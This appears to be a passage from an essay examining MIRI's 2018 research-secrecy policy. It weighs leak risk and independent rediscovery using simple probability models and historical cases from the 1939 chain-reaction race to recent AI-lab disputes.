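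Nanda wanted a large, thriving field that included academics, and he thought secrecy would damage it. He considered a "do no harm" standard unrealistic, but he thought researchers should still ask whether a result would directly help capabilities work without adding to understanding.

1a3orn, a commenter under Soares's post, argued that Soares was thinking of interpretability as a search for one big insight, which a group could keep to itself with little loss. If interpretability also involves building tools, it needs many users, because tools improve through thousands of small changes, as cars did. 1a3orn preferred a world in which capabilities were six months further on but everyone could easily look inside their models. Six months is five times the 1.2-month loss in the worked example, but this view still favours publishing because it assumes that alignment would gain much more than one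 month.

People who accept differential technological development can still disagree about whether publication helps alignment or capabilities more. One commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post reasoned that so few people worked on interpretability, and so many on capabilities, that sharing interpretability research must help alignment in relative terms. A commenter on the H3 case argued from the same imbalance that capabilities researchers would make use of any insight first, because there were more of them and their job was easier. Someone replied that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to a hard problem such as alignment may be hugely valuable. Nobody in these exchanges had measured either effect.

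*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still listed how to reduce the downside risks of interpretability research as an unsolved problem. In late 2026 Barez and colleagues accepted that researchers should sometimes hold back detailed analyses of a model's safeguards, because attackers could use them to get round the safeguards. But they opposed restricting interpretability research itself, because openness lets outsiders check results and find hidden failures.

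James Payor, one of MIRI's 2018 recruits, supported Soares. Payor admired Anthropic's research on the inner workings of language models but thought that publishing it had probably been harmful, and gave Hyena as an example of what it had inspired. When another researcher asked how sharing within a trusted cluster would work across organisations, however, Payor's best answer was to keep findings inside a single research group. Payor also suggested a website where authors would choose their readers, perhaps with a legal promise not to use the ideas for capabilities work, but could not picture it working.

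## Whether a small group can stop its insights from leaking

Payor's best answer was to keep findings inside one research group, which works only if the group can prevent leaks. More than five years before MIRI announced its policy, one of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that a group could do so.

The doubt came up in May 2013 in the comments on *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky's post about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous stakes. One reader wanted MIRI to describe more of its research problems, but gathered that it thought a lot of them too dangerous to describe. Yudkowsky replied that it was not "a lot", and that as far as he knew nothing anyone had discovered was imminently dangerous. He wrote that MIRI withheld some work so that projects trying to make AI safe could build up a long-term advantage over projects simply trying to build AGI. They could not do that if they shared every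 line of research until it looked dangerous, because by then everyone would have it.

Another commenter asked whether he really believed this was possible. The commenter argued that people and information now move so easily that a group can hide small, self-contained trade secrets but not "a large body of knowledge that needs to be actively developed".

This is a good objection, because a growing body of knowledge needs new people, and each of them has to learn what the others already know. But a large body of knowledge is also somewhat harder to leak. A researcher could tell a friend in one sentence that order theory solves a certain problem, but could not pass on three years of half-formed work that way. If MIRI's early research was like Faraday's notebooks, as Soares said, leaking it would have done little harm. The risk would grow as the ideas became clearer and shorter. MIRI meant to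 wait for that stage before releasing anything, so its research would have been easiest to leak once it became valuable.

Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, does not explain how MIRI would prevent leaks. He lists "logistical overhead" among the drawbacks of keeping research private but does not say what it would involve. No one asked about leaks in the twelve comments under Bensinger's link to the post. MIRI may have had precautions that it preferred not to disclose.

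### How an insight gets out

The most ordinary way for insights to leak is through conversation. MIRI's researchers worked in Berkeley among many other people who thought about AI risk, and in the summer of 2018 MIRI hosted 30 fellows as well as its interns. The LessWrong team had offices downstairs, according to a comment under *What I'll be doing at MIRI*. Hubinger also planned to continue his collaborations at OpenAI and DeepMind. A researcher talking with these people has to remember which of their own opinions depend on something secret. The commenter also warned against accepting secrets lightly, because people who hold them often find keeping track of this so tiring that they stop explaining their thinking to outsiders. That prevents leaks but also reduces the feedback they get.

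Some of what MIRI wanted to protect was too vague to sort in this way. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a team of about six people whom Soares loosely mentored in 2022 and 2023. The team worried that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for both alignment and capabilities. They feared that if they discussed their work with other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread through that community to OpenAI and speed up OpenAI's work.

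Kwa later estimated that the mindset had roughly a 15 per cent chance of being useful for capabilities. If it was, he thought it had a 15 per cent chance of spreading even if the team was careful, and a 50 per cent chance if they talked to many people without publishing. The chance that it was useful and also spread was therefore about 2 per cent in the first case and 7.5 per cent in the second. While he was on the project, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45 per cent, which triples both results. By 2023 he thought the team had acted on too little evidence and should have shared more.

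Soares replied that he only thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities, and that most ideas don't work. He also said that under his agreement with Vivek Hebbar, one of the team's first members, the others had to follow Hebbar's judgement about privacy, not Soares's. Soares had tried to explain this to everyone, perhaps without success. So even in a team of six, people could have different ideas of whose permission they needed.

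Employees who leave take everything they remember with them. Shlegeris went on to run Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and Hubinger moved to Anthropic. Nothing suggests that either passed on a MIRI secret, but both kept using what they had learned about the field. MIRI could not have stopped these moves, because California law voids most noncompete agreements. A nondisclosure agreement can forbid someone to reveal an idea, but it is much harder to enforce against someone who only uses the idea to think better in a new job, because the old employer would have to show where the thinking came from.

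Public statements also contain hints, such as MIRI's remarks about new foundations for optimisation and its use of Haskell. Charlie Steiner, commenting under Bensinger's link, sketched a possible alternative to neural networks and gradient descent, made of reusable units, each about the size of a human thought, with relatively few connections between them. Steiner doubted that any such alternative would make a model that recognises cats much less complicated. Readers could tell from the hints which question MIRI was asking, but Steiner had to make up an answer, and outsiders still cannot tell whether it was close to MIRI's.

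Theft threatens written notes and code more than unwritten ideas, so the software projects were more exposed than a conversation at a retreat. One commenter in a later discussion of MIRI expected that any powerful intelligence agency would hack or spy on MIRI if it learned that MIRI thought it was a year or two from AGI. MIRI's description of its work as "blue sky" research gave agencies little reason to do so. It is less clear whether anyone could protect a serious AGI project from theft. A participant in a discussion of information security called this an untested hypothesis and wanted it tested soon, because many plans for safe AI depend on the answer.

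News that something works can also help a competitor, even without any details. A laboratory that knows a problem has a solution can spend money on it with more confidence and stay with an approach after early failures. The Manhattan Project spent years and about two billion dollars finding out that an atomic bomb was possible, and after the bombing of Hiroshima, physicists in every country knew it.

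People around MIRI seem to have worried about this kind of news. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive. They argued that a real conversation about the subject would bring AI sooner. That seems unlikely, since a forecast contains no evidence that any particular method works.

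### Twenty people for five years

A simple model shows how quickly small risks add up. Suppose that 20 people know an insight and that each of them has a 1 per cent chance per year of leaking it, whatever the others do. The numbers are invented. One person keeps the secret for a year with probability 0.99, so all 20 keep it for five years with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times (20 people × 5 years):

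0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The group has about a 37 per cent chance of no leak, even though each member is very reliable. That chance depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so doubling the group lowers it as much as doubling the time.

| People who know | No leak after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 20 | 67% | 37% | 13% |
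| 30 | 55% | 22% | 5% |

In May 2019, MIRI reported that it had added three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and said six to eight hires by the end of 2019 were most likely. If a group of 20 adds three people a year and tells them everything, its chance of keeping the secret for five years is 27 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if it stayed at 20.

Turnover has a similar effect, because people who leave still know the secret. If a group stays at 20 but replaces four members each year, 36 people will know the secret by the fifth year, and the chance of no leak is about 24 per cent. That estimate is probably too high, since someone who has left for another AI laboratory has more occasions to use the insight than someone who has stayed.

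The assumed leak rate matters most. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the secret each year, a group of 20 has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it for five years. If each person's chance is 5 per cent, the group's chance falls below 1 per cent. Nobody has measured the rate for a group like MIRI, and both figures seem possible for sensible people who dislike gossip.

The model also treats the members as independent, but colleagues learn the same habits from the same managers. Suppose MIRI had an even chance of being a careful place, where each person's yearly risk of leaking is 0.1 per cent, or a careless one, where it is 1.9 per cent. The average risk would still be 1 per cent, but the chance of no leak in five years would rise to about 53 per cent. A group with strong shared habits therefore has better prospects than the simple calculation implies, if those habits are good.

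MIRI did not need to keep its secrets for ever, because Yudkowsky wanted an advantage and the policy was officially a delay. If 20 people each have a 1 per cent risk of leaking per year, the first leak comes after about five years on average, which could be very valuable if the group used the time well. Even after a leak, whoever heard the insight would have to understand and believe it before a competitor could use it, and in 2018 most machine learning researchers thought MIRI's interests rather odd.

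### Compartmentalisation at MIRI

An obvious way to improve these odds is compartmentalisation, limiting what members of an organisation may know of each other's work. By Taylor's account, MIRI did this in 2017. She writes that many researchers had secret projects she learned almost nothing about, and that she and others "were told not to even ask each other" what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal its existence to answer. Researchers were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

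Taylor left in 2017, the year before Soares announced the policy, so her account does not show whether the rule continued. It is one person's recollection, written some years later by a critic of MIRI.

Several readers were shocked that colleagues would keep secrets from each other. One who was familiar with classified work replied that this was entirely normal there. Even within a small group, people with security clearances can discuss a classified project only with those who need to know about it. Some projects are so secret that staff may not admit they exist or mention certain harmless words together. The commenter did not know how MIRI had applied its rules, and claimed only that the rules Taylor described were reasonable if MIRI really had something to hide.

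Another defender explained that such systems exist because no organisation can divide people into the trustworthy, who may know everything, and the untrustworthy, who may know nothing. An organisation can hire people who are unlikely to slip up, but reducing the risk further gets harder as it approaches zero. So it accepts that slips will happen and limits how much each person can reveal. A third commenter noted that a group that waits to write rules until it has a dangerous secret has probably waited too long.

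Taylor accepted that secrecy between colleagues can be reasonable, even about which secret projects exist. But she objected that the ban on asking concealed only who was working on a secret project at the time. Nobody could work out anything useful about AI from that, and a spy who wanted insights would do better to read published papers. She thought it would have been so clearly better to let people say that they had a secret project, without saying which, that she suspected MIRI of other motives, such as keeping people isolated and under control.

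Taylor's point about the information is convincing. The analogy with classified work supports hiding a project's contents, which MIRI could have done without forbidding the question. One commenter supposed that some researchers may have found it simpler to say nothing about anything, but Taylor answered that the rule was mandatory. Her inference about motives is weaker, because MIRI had little experience with secrecy and could easily have written a clumsy rule without wanting to dominate anyone.

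In this model, compartmentalisation reduces how much a leak gives away, but not the chance of a leak. Suppose MIRI splits its 20 people into four projects of five, and nobody knows anything about the projects they aren't on. Each project's chance of staying secret for five years rises from 37 to 78 per cent. The chance that all four stay secret is still 37 per cent, because 20 people are still keeping secrets, but a single leak now gives away only a quarter of the research.

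If MIRI limited which colleagues could hear an idea, it would lose the benefit it most wanted from the 2018 policy, free discussion of risky ideas among colleagues. Each extra colleague who hears an idea can improve it but also leak it. One of Taylor's readers made the same complaint more sharply, arguing that if people at MIRI understood the danger of AI, they should be able to talk to each other without a manager's permission.

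### Research closure

Leaks mattered so much to MIRI because of how it thought AGI might go well. Its 2017 fundraising post listed what a project would need to build the first AGI safely. The list included "research closure", which in practice means keeping findings secret, and strong "opsec" (operational security), the measures that stop outsiders from obtaining those findings. Yudkowsky discussed the same requirements in a 2017 essay on what makes an AGI project adequate.

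MIRI argued for closure because it expected the safe way of building AGI to be slower, so a careful project would need a technological lead large enough to spend substantial time on safety measures. If the project has a two-year lead and its main methods leak, competitors may be only a few months behind. The project must then cut its safety work short or let someone less careful finish first. This applies Yudkowsky's 2013 argument to the last stage of a race.

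The same list asked for trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good. These requirements matter more in a closed project, because outsiders cannot see its work and would find it hard to object in time. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

A group can stop publishing its research immediately, without new locks or software, but that doesn't protect the research from a stolen laptop or a talkative former employee. MIRI's 2018 announcement told the public about its nondisclosure policy but didn't describe its security.

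Some of MIRI's work stayed internal for reasons other than secrecy. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay went unpublished for years. When MIRI released it, almost unedited, a staff member explained that they had wanted to publish it but had repeatedly failed to produce a revision they were happy with. Someone at MIRI, probably Yudkowsky, had said much the same under the 2013 post: "The issue is almost never danger, it's just that writing stuff up is hard."

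### What has leaked from AI companies

Companies that build AI have had far more trouble with leaks than MIRI is known to have had. In November 2023 Reuters reported, from unnamed sources, that researchers at OpenAI had written to its board about a powerful discovery. The report linked it to a project called Q*, which could solve some mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this an "unfortunate leak". The next July Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling the project Strawberry, and in September 2024 the company released the resulting model, o1, which reasons at length before answering. Competitors had ten months' notice that OpenAI was excited about mathematical reasoning, but the press did not give them the method, so the leak mostly revealed that something worked.

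An earlier leak was closer to what MIRI feared, because it exposed some insights rather than model weights. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that an intruder had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The intruder took details about the design of the company's technology from an employee forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, who learned of the theft more than a year later only because someone talked to a newspaper.

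In the third case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Ding had taken confidential material about Google's AI chips and the supercomputers it builds from them while he was setting up a company in China. According to prosecutors, he copied text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this for about a year, although Google has one of the best security teams in the world.

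These companies are only partly comparable to a group of about 30. They have hundreds or thousands of employees, and if each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, a secret that 500 people know has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting the year. Their secrets are worth a great deal of money, competitors offer their staff enormous salaries, and reporters cultivate sources among them. MIRI had few people, chose them partly because they took the danger seriously, and worked on ideas that hardly anyone else wanted. But a small charity cannot pay for anything like Google's security, so it would have little chance of stopping a determined thief and perhaps little chance of noticing the theft.

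The companies' cases also give a distorted picture of how leaks happen. Ding left copies on a server, and the intruder at OpenAI left traces in a computer system, so investigators had evidence to find. A researcher who explains an idea over dinner leaves no such evidence, so if most insights leak that way, the public record will mainly contain the unusual cases.

No leak of MIRI's withheld research is publicly documented. The best evidence in MIRI's favour is that former insiders have described its secrecy rules and criticised them in detail without revealing the technical ideas. Taylor could not have revealed much because she had learned almost nothing about the secret projects, which is a modest success for compartmentalisation. Kwa could have revealed more, but discussed the chance that the ideas would spread without explaining them.

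Still, outsiders do not know what MIRI was hiding, so they would not recognise it in somebody else's paper, and the largest project failed, which gave people less reason to pass it on. Under the leak model, if every leak came to light, five years without one among 20 people would be strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent each, because at that risk it would happen less than once in a hundred times. It would be much weaker evidence on whether the risk was 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, since a clean record is only about two and a half times as likely at the lower figure. Most leaks would not come to light, so the real evidence is weaker than that.

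## Whether others would find the same insights anyway

Even if a group never leaks its research, outsiders may reach the same insights on their own. In MIRI's 2018 announcement, Nate Soares mentioned this possibility only once, when he listed "wasting time on duplicated efforts" among the drawbacks of waiting too long to release a result. He did not discuss whether independent rediscovery would also defeat the purpose of keeping the result secret.

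If an alignment researcher repeats MIRI's secret work, the world loses some of that researcher's time. But if a capabilities researcher repeats it, keeping it secret no longer protects anyone, and MIRI then has the drawbacks of secrecy without the benefit.

In a comment under Bensinger's link to the announcement, Alex Turner wrote that he was planning a dissertation on AI systems of limited ambition, which have little effect beyond their task, stop when a result is good enough, and let people correct them. He thought it would be frustrating to end up duplicating MIRI's insights about "some new optimization paradigm", though he understood MIRI's reasons for secrecy and thought the policy might be beneficial. Such overlap was plausible because MIRI was looking for a way to put an upper bound on the optimisation inside a program.

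Duplicated work has some value. Another commenter, John Maxwell, pointed to a NASA practice in which three teams write the same software separately and the spacecraft follows the majority, since the three are unlikely to make the same mistake. He thought AI safety could use several independent teams for the same reason. But the teams would eventually have to compare results, which they cannot do while one of them keeps its results secret.

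An alignment researcher who independently reaches a finding that MIRI has withheld may publish it without knowing that MIRI thought it risky, as Turner would have done in a dissertation. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse. If five groups hold the same idea, and each has a 20 per cent chance of deciding it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 67 per cent. MIRI could have reduced this risk by quietly telling the alignment researchers closest to its work, which the policy allowed.

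Soares probably said so little about rediscovery because he thought hardly anyone else was asking MIRI's questions. He wrote that keeping results private would feel like it had much greater downsides if the rest of the world were as troubled by MIRI's confusions as MIRI was. He also believed that deconfusion regularly comes from small communities "thinking the right kinds of thoughts". The history of science offers some support for this, but it also includes a great many discoveries that several people made at about the same time.

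### Simultaneous discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention needs talented people and existing knowledge to build on. There are always some talented people, so once the necessary knowledge exists, somebody is likely to make the invention, and often more than one person does.

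Robert Merton, another sociologist, took the argument further in 1961. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases of multiple discovery, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton thought that most discoveries with a single discoverer would also have been made by others if the first result hadn't been published. Scientists who see their result in somebody else's paper usually drop the work, so lists of multiple discoveries leave them out.

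This part of Merton's argument applies to MIRI's policy because other people stop looking for a discovery once it is published, but not if it is withheld. The number of discoveries credited to only one person therefore understates how likely others are to find a withheld one.

Lists like these do not show how common simultaneous discovery is, because nobody counted the discoveries that only one person made. In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested that chance could account for Merton's figures. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples. On average, 368 apples have no hands on them, 368 have one, 184 have two and 61 have three. The figures for two and three hands are close to Merton's 179 double and 51 triple discoveries. Of the apples that anyone touches, 58 per cent have only one hand on them, so in Price's model most discoveries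 would have a single discoverer.

Price's model underestimates the number of discoveries made independently by many people. It predicts fewer than one with six or more discoverers, but Merton and Barber found eleven. One explanation is that some discoveries are much easier to make than others at a given time, because many people have the same tools and are working on the same problem.

Calculus shows how much it matters whether others would find the same insights anyway. Soares cited Archimedes as someone who did useful work in calculus thousands of years before it became a formal subject. Few people after Archimedes could build on his methods, and mathematicians took nearly nineteen centuries to overtake him. Newton worked out his version in the 1660s and mostly kept it to himself, but other mathematicians were already working on tangents and areas with the same algebra, and Leibniz had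 his own version about ten years later.

In 2018 MIRI's position was in some ways closer to that of Archimedes. Soares gave several reasons why MIRI was well placed to make progress, including its record of similar work, its researchers' taste for foundational questions, and the intuitions they had built up together. Few outsiders had any of these, which made rediscovery less likely. But he also wrote that 2018 was an unusually easy time for this research because deep learning had made the field of AI so lively, which helped outsiders as well as MIRI.

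Capabilities researchers might not need MIRI's insights. Soares wrote that humanity could "hill-climb its way to AGI" without a coherent idea of what optimisation is, just as evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Companies did make AI systems much more powerful this way after 2018. Keeping a theory secret can therefore fail to protect anyone, because others can gain the same capabilities without it.

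### Bostrom's analysis

MIRI could have drawn on Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (*Global Policy*, 2017) for an analysis of how long secrets about AI matter. The paper considers what happens if AI developers share their code and scientific ideas. Bostrom expected more openness to speed up AI only modestly. He was more concerned that it would make the final stage of the race closer and leave the leader too little time for safety work, the same danger that led MIRI to want to keep its research secret.

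Bostrom was worried about the final stage of AI development, so the effect of publishing today depends on how far away that stage is. If advanced AI is a long way off, he wrote, whatever a project publishes now may well have spread widely by then anyway. A project could publish early, while doing so does little harm, and become secretive later. But he noted that openness a project can end whenever it likes is not a convincing promise to share the benefits of AI, and that a project that starts out open gives up an option if it is easier to go from secrecy to openness than the other way round. MIRI's policy kept that option, since a project cannot take back an idea it has published.

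Bostrom's point about timing complicates Soares's main fear, which was that capabilities researchers would have many years to exploit MIRI's ideas. They would then also have many years to find the ideas themselves. If AGI came soon, they would have little time to do either. Secrecy therefore does the most good when an insight takes much longer to find than to exploit. That may be true of some deep insights, but Soares did not argue that it was true of MIRI's.

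Bostrom also thought that a small group could gain a large lead through a breakthrough in algorithms but not through computing power, because governments and big companies can buy computers. He expected such breakthroughs to be "more lumpy, stochastic, and local" when developers keep their work secret. He illustrated part of the argument with a model he called too simple to be realistic. In the model, building AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. If *n* researchers share everything, the probability that they have any given idea after *y* years is 1 − e^(−*rny*), and the probability that they have all *k* is (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*.

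Suppose each researcher has a 1 per cent chance a year of finding a given idea. Over five years, a lone researcher has about a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and a team of 20 has about a 63 per cent chance. If AI needs only one idea, the team is 13 times as likely to succeed. If it needs three, the team is about 2,200 times as likely, because both chances are cubed. Large groups therefore have a great advantage when everybody works in secret, but when everybody publishes, a small group can win by adding the last idea to what the others have found.

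A theory that combines several insights is much harder for outsiders to rediscover than any one of its parts, but it is also harder for a group of MIRI's size to complete alone.

### Five outside groups

A similar model gives a rough idea of how long one insight might stay exclusive. Suppose five outside groups are working on related problems, and each finds the insight at a rate of 10 per cent a year, independently of the others. Their combined rate is 0.5 a year. The chance that none of them has found it after three years is

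e^(−0.5 × 3) = e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

The group's own members may also leak it. If each of the 20 people in the earlier leak model has a 1 per cent risk of leaking it each year, together they add 0.2 to the yearly rate, and the chance that it stays secret falls to e^(−2.1), or 12 per cent.

| Years | Leaks only | Rediscovery only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 61% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 22% | 12% |
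| 5 | 37% | 8% | 3% |

With these invented numbers, perfect security would raise the chance of an insight staying secret for three years only from 12 to 22 per cent, so a group in this position would gain little from stricter rules about who may talk to whom. Security would matter a great deal if only one outside group were looking, because the chance would be 41 per cent with leaks and 74 per cent without them. MIRI was probably nearer to the second situation in 2018, although it could not have known how many people were looking, partly because companies do not announce everything they are working on.

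The answer also depends on whether outsiders share their findings. Suppose the valuable result combines three ideas, and each group finds each idea at the same 10 per cent rate. If all five groups work in secret, the chance that at least one of them has all three ideas after three years is about 8 per cent. If they publish as they go, the chance that they have all three between them is 47 per cent. Others would therefore have been less likely to find MIRI's results if they had also kept their work secret. In 2018, however, the big AI laboratories still published much of their work.

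The model treats every idea as equally easy to find, but Merton's cases with six or more discoverers suggest otherwise. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be easy to find, with each group finding it at a rate of 19 per cent a year, or obscure, with each finding it at 1 per cent. The average rate is still 10 per cent, but the chance that the idea stays exclusive for three years rises to 46 per cent. If it does, there is a 94 per cent chance that it was obscure. The secrets that last are therefore mostly ideas that hardly anybody else is looking for, perhaps because others see no use for them.

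### Back to the decision to publish

In the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by 12 months made publishing slightly worse than withholding. If others would find the same insight within six months, publishing can bring dangerous AI forward by at most six months. The expected acceleration then falls from 1.2 months to at most 0.10 × 6 = 0.6 months, which is less than the 1-month gain for alignment, so MIRI should publish. The break-even chance rises from one in twelve to one in six.

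The first rediscovery by one of the five outside groups takes two years on average, but it can come within a few months or after much longer than a year. Allowing for this variation, publishing a hazardous insight would bring dangerous AI forward by at most 9.4 months on average, for an expected loss of about 0.94 months. Publishing would then come out ahead by only a tiny margin, so the invented figures cannot show which policy is better.

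Both results assume that the gain for alignment stays at one month. That is reasonable if the rediscoverer is a company that keeps the idea to itself, since alignment researchers elsewhere would still learn it only from MIRI. But if the rediscoverer would publish the idea after six months, alignment researchers would soon have it anyway, so alignment would gain less from MIRI publishing first. If the gain fell to half a month, withholding would be slightly better again. The chance of rediscovery is therefore a stronger reason to publish when competitors are secretive, as the leading AI companies have mostly become.

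Bostrom's argument about races adds a further complication. A company that finds an idea alone may use it to build a lead, while publication gives the idea to every company at once. Whether publication is worse depends on how careful the leading company would be.

### Chain reactions in 1939

The best-known attempt to stop scientists from publishing a dangerous insight failed because several groups reached it at about the same time. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, though he did not yet know which element would work.

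At the end of 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that neutrons can split uranium. Nuclear physicists could now see that the next question was whether a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others. By March 1939 two teams in New York, Szilard with Walter Zinn and Enrico Fermi's group, were measuring this, as was Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris. Szilard had written to Joliot-Curie in February to ask whether physicists should hold back their results, because a chain reaction might lead to bombs.

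Joliot-Curie's group published its first result in *Nature* in March. Szilard and his allies offered to delay the American papers if the French would stop publishing, but the French refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and news of related American work had already reached the press. The New York groups then published too. In April the Paris group estimated that each splitting atom released about 3.5 neutrons. The estimate was too high, but physicists could see that a chain reaction might be possible. Within days, two German chemists wrote to their country's war office about the possibility of a new explosive.

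Szilard needed every group to agree, so one refusal defeated his plan. Even without that refusal, he might not have gained much time. The measurement took weeks and used equipment that many laboratories had, so others would probably have made it within months. MIRI could keep its own research secret without anyone else's agreement, but it could not stop others from publishing.

Szilard had more success the following year, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably contaminated and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference this made, but the case suggests that a secret lasts longer when the result is hard to get right,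 because a competitor with a wrong answer may stop looking for the right one.

### From o1 to R1

AI companies have provided a more recent test. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning and showed that results improved with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the training method, and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

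On 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on difficult mathematics. DeepSeek also published its method, which was simple in outline. An early version, R1-Zero, worked on problems whose answers a computer could check, and training reinforced whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from about 16 to 71 per cent during training. Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a similar approach the same week.

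DeepSeek had a good base for developing R1. In February 2024, seven months before o1 came out, it had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used. But it also knew from o1 that the general approach worked. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs of OpenAI's models, while DeepSeek says R1 did not learn by copying reasoning from them. The case therefore combines rediscovery and hints in unknown proportions.

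OpenAI's secret seems to have lasted much longer than four months if one counts from when the company had the idea. Reuters reported on Q*, the project behind o1, fourteen months before R1 appeared. The idea stayed reasonably exclusive until OpenAI showed what it could do, and competitors then caught up quickly. A company has to show such things to make money. MIRI had the advantage of having no product to sell, so it could have kept quiet even about a success.

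### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 two groups of researchers disagreed about whether one had rediscovered the other's idea or learned of it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof, which about 10,000 AI agents had worked on, settled one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems.

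Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related questions with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, but they had not published their work. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* takes its title from a remark that Buckmaster says an OpenAI employee made to him two days before the announcement. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it had learned about from the pair's work, and whether private material from his use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part.

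Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* for Axios, reported that OpenAI said it started work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. The company denied looking at Buckmaster's or Alpöge's user data for the proof. It said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different, judging by the pair's work, which OpenAI could now see.

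Both teams also relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had suggested with Fan Zheng. Ogburn and Thomas would have expected two discoveries here, since the necessary knowledge was public and both teams had powerful AI.

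OpenAI's account is therefore consistent with independent rediscovery of the proof, but the rumour still influenced what the company worked on. Altman said that OpenAI was curious whether its models could do what Anthropic's had reportedly done. If the rumour came from someone who knew about unpublished work, a leak about what was possible led OpenAI to rediscover how to do it. Nobody has shown that anything more leaked.

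Even with named people, dated messages and a finished proof, outsiders to the dispute cannot fully distinguish a leak from rediscovery. MIRI would have found this even harder. It might never have learned that one of its ideas had been used in a company's model, and if the idea had appeared in a paper, MIRI would have had to guess whether an employee had talked. The distinction matters because better security can reduce leaks but not rediscovery, for which the remedy may be to release results earlier.

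### AI agents and the life of a secret

OpenAI went from a rumour to a published proof in a week. If AI agents can search for ideas at this speed, secrets may not last as long as they did when only people were searching. In Bostrom's model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of researchers, so adding thousands of agents should raise it. The increase would probably be less than proportional, though, because copies of the same AI are likely to think alike.

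The best measurement of the general speed-up covers one company, Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, studied how much AI was accelerating research there. According to a commentary on the study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution.

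If all five outside groups in the model also worked twice as fast, the chance that an insight stayed exclusive for three years would fall from 22 to 5 per cent, or to 14 per cent at the low end of METR's range and 1 per cent at the high end. This is a rough use of METR's figure, which measures how quickly models improve, not how quickly anyone finds a particular idea.

A secret that lasts less time may be just as useful if its holders also work faster. A company that doubles its speed can do two years' work in one. But a small charity may not be able to keep up. OpenAI put the cost of its Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", which is on the scale of MIRI's spending in all of 2018.

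Some secrets are also much easier for agents to find than others. The Navier–Stokes problem had a precise statement, and a computer could check whether a proof was correct. In most of MIRI's work, the researchers did not yet know exactly what they were asking. Soares wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". Ten thousand agents can search for a proof of a given statement, but it is less clear what to tell them when nobody knows what would count as an answer. For a group like MIRI, a well-posed question may therefore be the most valuable secret, because anyone who has it can pay agents to look for the answer. MIRI published its questions in 2018, but only in vague terms.

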